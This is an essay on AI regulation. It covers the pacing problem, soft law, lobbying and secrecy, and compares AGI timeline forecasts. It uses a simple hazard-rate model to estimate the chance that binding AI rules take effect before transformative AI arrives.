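Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is one of the main writers on the "pacing problem", in which a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through law. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology in 2021.

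Laws on new technology arrive late and become outdated quickly. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* gives a good reason for the delay, which is that regulators who act at the first sign of a technology may waste their effort if it fizzles out. Frontier AI is past that stage, and three states and the EU have already legislated. Wallach and Marchant make the stronger point that rushed rules will probably be "obsolete by the time the ink dries".

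The DNA guidelines show how hard it can be to update a rule. An NIH committee began revising them in January 1977, but the new version didn't take effect until January 2, 1979. The process included a scientific workshop, two public hearings, 170 letters and a review led by the health department's chief lawyer. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, AI would progress as much during a two-year revision as it would have in about four years at the earlier rate. Scientists waiting for the DNA revision had to follow rules that were too strict. Outdated AI rules would more likely be too weak, because newer models can do more damage.

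Marchant prefers "soft law", meaning codes, standards and guidelines that nobody can directly enforce in court, because it is easier to change. But he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure their commitments were met. The better ones relied on other organisations to enforce them. In stem cell research, for example, leading journals refuse papers from scientists who can't show that they followed the field's standards. Insurers could similarly refuse to cover AI companies that ignore a code.

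A law can also include a way to update itself. The 1979 DNA guidelines did, and they provided for their own abolition once they were no longer needed. A statute could require model testing and let an agency revise the list of tests every few months. The American state laws leave most updating to the developers, which keeps the rules current but also lets companies weaken them. The pacing problem is therefore mainly an obstacle to changing conduct, and careful drafting can reduce it.

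### Competition between companies and with China

A national law would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause, because it would also bind the company's American competitors, though it would constrain Chinese ones much less.

How much competition with China matters depends on how much a rule slows AI companies down. It is a weak objection to the laws passed so far, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue can publish a framework and hire an auditor without much delay. It is a serious objection to a mandatory pause. Holding back a company's models for six months could let a Chinese developer catch up, and legislators would be much less willing to pass such a rule. The EU can avoid part of the problem because its duties also apply to Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe.

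Strict local rules don't always drive an industry away. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* describes research by the historian Robin Scheffler, who found that biotechnology companies set up in Cambridge after the city passed its DNA ordinance. Nearby towns copied the rules, and the state's biotechnology council and property developers eventually joined those asking for them. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, which would have attracted these companies anyway, and the rules became easier to live with as the feared hazards failed to appear.

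### Secrecy and political influence

Developers keep most of the evidence about their models' risks to themselves. INPO never published its grades either, but its system worked because people with power over a plant could find out how it was performing. Rival executives heard the grades, the insurer could read them, and INPO told the NRC about serious problems. The public doesn't need to see everything as long as someone who can impose a penalty does. In Illinois, however, even the officials who enforce the AI law may receive a redacted audit.

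Secrecy would also make an AI version of INPO hard to build. When the oil industry considered creating its own version, a federal regulator warned that companies might refuse to let inspectors from competitors see their technical secrets. AI developers have at least as many secrets to protect. Employees could reveal some of them, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers it protects. Secrecy mainly affects enforcement, since it has not stopped legislatures from passing laws.

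Developers' political influence often weakens laws more than it stops them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

Offshore drilling shows that lobbying can also cause long delays. The American Petroleum Institute was the industry's main lobbyist and also wrote many of its safety standards, which the government then adopted as regulations. An industry representative told the commission investigating the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". For years the institute resisted a rule requiring every company to prove it had a complete system for managing safety. The government imposed the rule only after the spill, almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar one.

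Companies sometimes come to support regulation they had resisted. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have wanted its competitors to face the same rules, or it may have expected a stricter law anyway and hoped to influence the wording. Its support would probably help amendments pass sooner, but legislators might have to weaken them to keep that support.

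## The chance that binding rules arrive before transformative AI

Some forecasters think AI could match people at nearly all intellectual work by 2028, while others expect it around 2050. If the earlier date is right, governments will have time to enforce the AI laws they have already passed and perhaps add a few simple duties. If the later date is right, even a process as slow as engineering registration might finish before then.

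### What the forecasts measure

The most common stand-in for transformative AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Forecasters disagree about what would count. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so the prediction will be hard to grade.

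The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more carefully and gives later dates. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, in April and May. Under its definition, AGI must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

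The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. If we include the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century, the experts' median date is probably closer to 2057.

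Experts in the same survey were also asked how AI would rank among history's most important technologies by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity within about 14 years. This question is closer to transformative AI than the one about AGI, and the answers suggest an earlier date.

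Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI sooner. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that in October he predicted it within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. His standard for AGI is a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human mind. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any professional could pass that test, so his standard is in some ways higher than the panel's, though it sets no limit on cost. In June he was still saying three to five years. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI's impact would be ten times that of the industrial revolution and come ten times as fast.

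Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, forecasts an easier milestone he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In November 2026 he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he put the chance at 50%. He also said there that he expected full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. His estimates imply full AGI in the early 2030s, a few years later than Hassabis predicts.

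*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August survey of Anthropic's staff and American adults. In it, 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of the adults thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The 91% is a share of employees, not the probability they gave. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the question was about technical ability, regardless of whether anyone would use AI for the work.

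The survey's economic results are more relevant to transformation. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers about work into an economic model. The median Anthropic employee's answers implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, while the median adult's implied 5.4%. Growth of 17.1% a year would double the economy in less than five years, which would be transformative by almost any definition. But the 17.1% estimate depends on Anthropic's economic model as well as its employees' opinions.

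The shortest forecast is from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They moved their dates earlier mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this much AI-driven acceleration by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors. Their forecast also relies heavily on METR's assessment, which outsiders can check only in part.

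### Thresholds that AI has already reached

AI has already done several things that people once treated as signs of AGI, or at least as distant goals. In 2025 a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By September 2026 AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that this came more than three years earlier than he had forecast.

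That month OpenAI also published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI scientists, the median answer was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040.

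The panel's record is therefore a reason to think its AGI dates are too late. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, though experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades company leaders more harshly. By September it had settled five prominent predictions and counted only the Olympiad medal as correct. One of the four misses was Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude's share of Anthropic's own code passed 90% in 2026, so his date was about a year early for his own company. The ledger marks a prediction wrong if it misses its date, while Todd gives some credit for being close.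 By either method, company leaders' dates look somewhat early, but less wrong than a forecast that was decades too late.

Todd notes that, despite these achievements, AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected. The panel may have badly underestimated what AI can do but still be roughly right about when it will transform the world.

### A race between two waiting times

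A simple model can turn these forecasts into a chance that a norm becomes binding before transformative AI arrives. It assumes that neither event affects the other and that each has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of happening in the next year stays the same however long people have already waited.

Let *a* be the hazard rate for transformative AI and *n* the hazard rate for the norm. The chance that AI hasn't arrived after *t* years is e^(−at). This chance is one half at the median wait for AI, *A*, so a = ln 2 / A. Similarly, n = ln 2 / N, where *N* is the median wait for the norm.

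In a very short period, dt, the norm has a chance of n·dt of arriving and AI has a chance of a·dt. If one of them arrives in that period, the chance that it was the norm is n / (n + a). The rates never change, so this fraction is the same whenever the first arrival happens. Replacing the rates with the medians gives:

P(norm first) = n / (n + a) = (1/N) / (1/N + 1/A) = A / (A + N)

Both waits are measured from December 2026. For transformative AI, a median of 24 years matches the expert panel's 2050, and a median of four years matches Hassabis's forecast with a year or two added, because company leaders' forecasts have tended to be early. For the norm to become binding, 30 years is roughly how long medicine and law took to go from a national code to strong enforcement, and three years is about how long Europe took to go from the first AI pledges to a duty backed by fines.

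| Median wait for the norm | AI in 24 years | AI in 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 44% | 12% |
| 3 years | 89% | 57% |

For example, if the median time is 30 years for a norm to become binding and four years for transformative AI to arrive, the chance that the norm becomes binding first is 4 / (4 + 30), or about 12%. A norm with a three-year median would be nearly five times as likely to become binding in time. These percentages are only as accurate as the medians behind them, but they show that the type of rule matters about as much as the AI forecast.

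The panel's answers about AI's importance fall between the two columns. A 70% chance within 14 years corresponds to a median of about eight years. With that median, the slower norm would have a 21% chance of arriving before transformative AI, and the faster one a 73% chance.

### Dropping the constant rate

Assuming a constant rate is fairly reasonable for the panel's AI forecast. With a median of 24 years, a constant rate gives a 25% chance by 2036 and a 75% chance by 2074. The experts' own answers were 2039 and 2065.

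This assumption is much less reasonable for a slow norm. It implies that a norm with a 30-year median has about a 9% chance of becoming binding in the first four years, even if nobody has yet drafted a bill or founded an association to campaign for one. Most of the norm's 12% chance of becoming binding before transformative AI arrives comes from these unrealistically quick successes.

Suppose instead that the norm has no chance at all for ten years, while people organise and agree on standards, and then has a median wait of another 20. Its overall median is still 30 years. If AI has a four-year median, the norm can come first only if two things happen:

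- AI fails to arrive during the first ten years, which has a chance of 2^(−10/4), or about 18%.
- The norm then beats AI, which has a chance of 4 / (4 + 20), or about 17%.

Multiplying these gives about 3%, a quarter of the earlier answer. If the median time until transformative AI is 24 years, the same change reduces the chance that the norm becomes binding first only from 44% to 41%. The years of preparation therefore matter most if AI is close, because a campaign that hasn't started yet would almost certainly finish too late.

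### What the model leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that AI and the norm don't affect each other. More capable models can cause more serious incidents, which can hasten rules. Kanchwala relays a report that Hassabis warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless companies and governments raise their standards.

We can add such an incident to the worst case in the table, where the median wait is 30 years for the norm and four years for AI. Suppose the median wait for the incident is two years, and the incident cuts the norm's remaining median wait to two years. The incident then has a 64% chance of coming before both the norm and AI, and if it does, the norm has a 67% chance of arriving before AI. Including the 4% chance that the norm arrives before both the incident and AI, the norm's overall chance of arriving before AI rises from 12% to 47%.

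That is too optimistic, because some disasters, like the early bridge and dam failures, lead to no new rules. If an incident speeds up the norm only half the time and otherwise changes nothing, the chance is 29%. The effect also depends on whether someone has a proposal ready and whether the incident happens before AI transforms society.

A binding rule could also affect when transformative AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but their forecast assumes no major deliberate slowdown. If governments did impose a pause, other norms would have more time to become binding. A duty to publish safety documents would slow development much less.

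The model also counts only the first law, which may cover only one state or country. Suppose the United States, the EU and China each need to adopt a rule, and their waits are independent, each with a median of three years. If the median wait for transformative AI is four years, the chance that all three act in time is only 33%, compared with 57% for a single one. Governments copy each other, so the chance might be higher, but competition between the United States and China might equally slow both down.

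A binding rule may also fail to make anyone safer. California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026 but did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. If a rule has an even chance of changing what developers do, a 57% chance of having one in time means a 29% chance of having one that works. Hassabis has argued that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and that legislators should wait until people understand the technology better. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules that would be hard to change, but a poor one against reporting duties, which would help legislators understand the technology.

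The deadline depends on what the rule is for. If AGI takes five years to change the economy, a rule about its effects on jobs has five more years to become binding. With a median of four years until AGI, the extra time raises the chance of meeting the deadline from 12% to 21% for the slower norm and from 57% to 87% for the faster one. A rule against building a model that helps people make biological weapons has to be in force before a company trains that model, which could happen well before AGI.

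### How the answer differs between rules

An estimate of this chance is most useful when it is for a particular rule. The table adds a third possible timeline for AI, with a median of one year until arrival, because the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range is an even chance of arrival before 2028.

| Rule | Assumed wait for the rule | AI in 24 years | AI in 4 years | AI in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
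| Reporting duty: first penalty | 3-year median | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| Mandatory audit: Illinois duty takes effect | Fixed date, January 1, 2028 | 97% | 83% | 48% |
| International rule | 20-year median | 55% | 17% | 5% |
| Personal licence for AI engineers | No chance for 10 years, then a 20-year median | 41% | 3% | Almost 0% |

Some developers in Europe and California already have legal reporting duties, so the first such law came before transformative AI under every forecast used here. The table therefore shows the chance that the first penalty will also come before it. The median delay of three years between law and penalty is based on Illinois's medical board, which began revoking licences about three years after the state passed its 1877 law.

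Illinois has already passed the audit law, so the calculation needs only the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by the audit's start date. The high percentages assume that Congress doesn't override the law first. If the first audit reports come only at the end of 2028, the 83% chance falls to 70%. These percentages don't include the chance that the auditors will miss the most serious problems.

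A personal licence is the least likely to arrive in time because most of the preparation hasn't happened. Software engineers needed 15 years just to get from the first Texas licence to a national examination. A requirement that a named officer approve each release could arrive much sooner, because a legislature could add it to an existing law.

The figure for an international rule is the most speculative. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect in 1989, about 15 years after scientists first warned about them. The twenty-year median is the midpoint of these two successes, but many proposed treaties never take effect. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier developers and might be quicker to negotiate. If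 it had a ten-year median, its chance of arriving before transformative AI with a four-year median would be 29%, compared with 17% for the international rule.
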